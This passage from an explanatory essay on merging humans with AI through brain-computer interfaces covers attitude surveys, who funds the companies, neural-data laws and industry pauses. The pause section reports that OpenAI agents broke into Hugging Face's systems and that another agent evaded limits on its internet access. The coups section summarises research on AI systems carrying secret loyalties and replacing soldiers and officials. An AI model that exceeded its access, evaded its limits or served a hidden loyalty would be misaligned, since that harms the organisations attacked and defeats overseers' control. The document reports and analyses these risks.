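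The most recent research is a pair of German experiments published in November 2026. In the first, reported in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026), 1,142 people each read one of twelve short descriptions of a futuristic wearable BCI. The device affected sight, hand control or concentration, and it restored a lost ability, maintained a normal one, improved it or took it beyond the usual human range. People rated statements such as "If I had access to this technology, I would use it" from 1 to 7. They were keener on devices that restored an ability than on the others, and less keen on devices for concentration than on those for sight or hands. These differences closely followed how fair and morally right people thought the device was.

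Each person read a randomly assigned description, so the descriptions must have caused the differences. But the average rating was 4.6, slightly above the midpoint, so many Germans seem open to a device they can take off. Some of the researchers work for Volkswagen, and their second experiment featured BCIs that helped drivers.

EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026) reports on a commercial poll from the same month that also asked about wearable devices. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 500 American consumers. The 39% in the headline expressed interest in brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, which is weaker than saying they would use it.

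Answers can look even more favourable when the question doesn't mention a device. For the European Commission's *European citizens’ knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), interviewers asked people in autumn 2024 whether new technologies in several areas would have a good effect on our way of life in the next 20 years. In the EU, 73% expected a good effect from "brain and cognitive enhancement", compared with 55% for AI. Some of the 73% may have been thinking of treatments for dementia.

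| Survey | What people were asked about | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| El-Osta and colleagues | Considering an implant if completely paralysed | 78% |
| El-Osta and colleagues | Considering an implant for better memory or attention | 13% |
| Pew Research Center | Wanting a chip to process information better | 20% |
| EconoTimes | Interest in a wearable device for sleep, focus or mood | 39% |
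| European Commission | Expecting good effects from brain and cognitive enhancement | 73% |

The British percentages are of the people who took part. Together, the surveys suggest that people object more to surgery and to enhancing healthy people than to brain technology itself. A company that avoided surgery, as Merge Labs hopes to, might meet much less resistance.

None of these questions described a merger with an AI system, and hardly anyone who answered had used a BCI. People's views could also change quickly once their colleagues had one.

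### Who would own the machines

Musk told Axios that he wanted a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it. Torres expects the opposite and asks who will own the computers on which digital minds run.

So far, very rich people own or fund many of the companies. ISPR's *Why brain implants are more than a sci-fi fantasy* (2026) lists three that want to reach the brain with ultrasound: Altman's Merge Labs; Nudge, founded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Fred Ehrsam; and Gestala, a Chinese company co-founded by the internet billionaire Chen Tianqiao. According to the newsletter Stay Tuned with Preet Bharara, Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025 at a valuation of $9 billion, far more than its rivals Synchron, Precision Neuroscience and Paradromics had raised. Olson cites figures from the data firm PitchBook showing that annual venture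 capital investment in neurotechnology grew from $293 million to $2.3 billion in a decade.

Torres may be wrong about who gets to merge, since companies would probably earn more by selling mergers widely, but still be right to worry about ownership. A person could own an implant but rent the AI system that made it useful. The company running that system could raise its price, change its behavior or switch it off. Rita Leggett's case shows how badly someone can suffer when a company fails.

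The company could also influence its users. Suppose a country has 100 million voters, and half of them have merged with the company's AI. If the company quietly got 2% of those users to switch from one candidate to the other, a million votes would change sides and the margin would move by two million. Power would still be concentrated in the company, even if each user were as able as Musk hopes.

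In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine coups, a more direct route to power. They point out that soldiers and officials have stopped past coups by refusing orders, and that AI systems could take their place.

"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three dangers. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obeyed only the leader. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that others trusted, including military ones. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. The paper recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions.

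Their argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace soldiers and officials. A coup would also be harder in a country where rival groups had equally good systems. The argument doesn't require anyone to merge with machines, but Musk could use it to support merging, because millions of people with powerful AI of their own would be harder to subdue. They would need to control that AI themselves, though. If one company had built a secret loyalty into all of it, the people who should have resisted the coup would be helping it, perhaps without realising.

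### Rules for brain data

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the broadest international rules, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, in November 2025. According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, the Recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy, make treatments available fairly and prevent misuse by employers and businesses. It also warns of products that influence behaviour or make people dependent. But it is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes.

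Some binding laws already protect brain data. In 2021 Chile changed its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data its headset had recorded from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025.

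Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or means to use it, to identify someone. California's law has no such condition, but it excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of data. In California, a firm would therefore be handling neural data if it worked out a person's mood from a headset, but not if it did so from their typing.

Scholars disagree about whether brain data needs special rules. IT Edge News' *Ethics of neurotechnology* names the American law professor Nita Farahany as a co-chair of the group that drafted UNESCO's text. She argues for a right to "cognitive liberty", which would give people control over their own brains and mental experiences. She thinks people need this right before devices become common, because their thoughts are the last thing they can keep private. Anna Wexler, who studies consumer brain devices at the University of Pennsylvania,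 is more sceptical of special rules. Today's consumer headsets reveal little about what their wearers are thinking, and people's searches and messages may reveal much more.

For present devices, the sceptics seem right that what a company learns about someone matters more than which organ it measured. Implants that decode inner speech make Farahany's case stronger, because people have less control over what they think than over what they type. An AI system that had merged with someone would need constant access to such thoughts. It would also change them, but most of these laws are about collecting data.

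The laws also do little about competition. According to the Pew Research Center, some American states have banned employers from requiring implants. Under such a ban, Ana's boss couldn't order her to get one, but she could still lose clients to Ben. Regulators of medical devices mainly weigh the benefits and risks to the patient, so they might approve an implant that was safe for Ben without considering how it would affect Ana.

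### Can developers hold back?

Events in 2026 gave some evidence that companies can slow down even when competing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent evaded limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October.

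Between these pauses, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

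A player who cared only about the score in Ana and Ben's game would not have paused alone, so the pauses are weak evidence against the bleakest reading of the game. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed failures that could have brought it lawsuits and new regulation, so stopping may have been in its own interest. It began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, within a week of resuming the large training run. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as one would expect from the game.

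The pauses therefore don't show whether a company would hold back a product that worked exactly as its customers wished but made society worse off, or whether rivals would keep to a joint agreement for years. If five companies each had an independent 95% chance of keeping one, the chance that all five kept it would be 77%. With 100 parties, it would be 0.6%. This is a reason to aim any limit on merging at the few companies that could make the devices rather than the millions of people who might want them.

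Many Americans would support outside control of AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Americans were also much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Merging would give people AI's abilities directly.

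The timing of a pause would matter more for mergers than for AI training. When OpenAI pauses a training run, the unfinished model gains no abilities. If a government stopped the sale of implants after a million people had merged, those people would keep their advantage, and nobody else could catch up.
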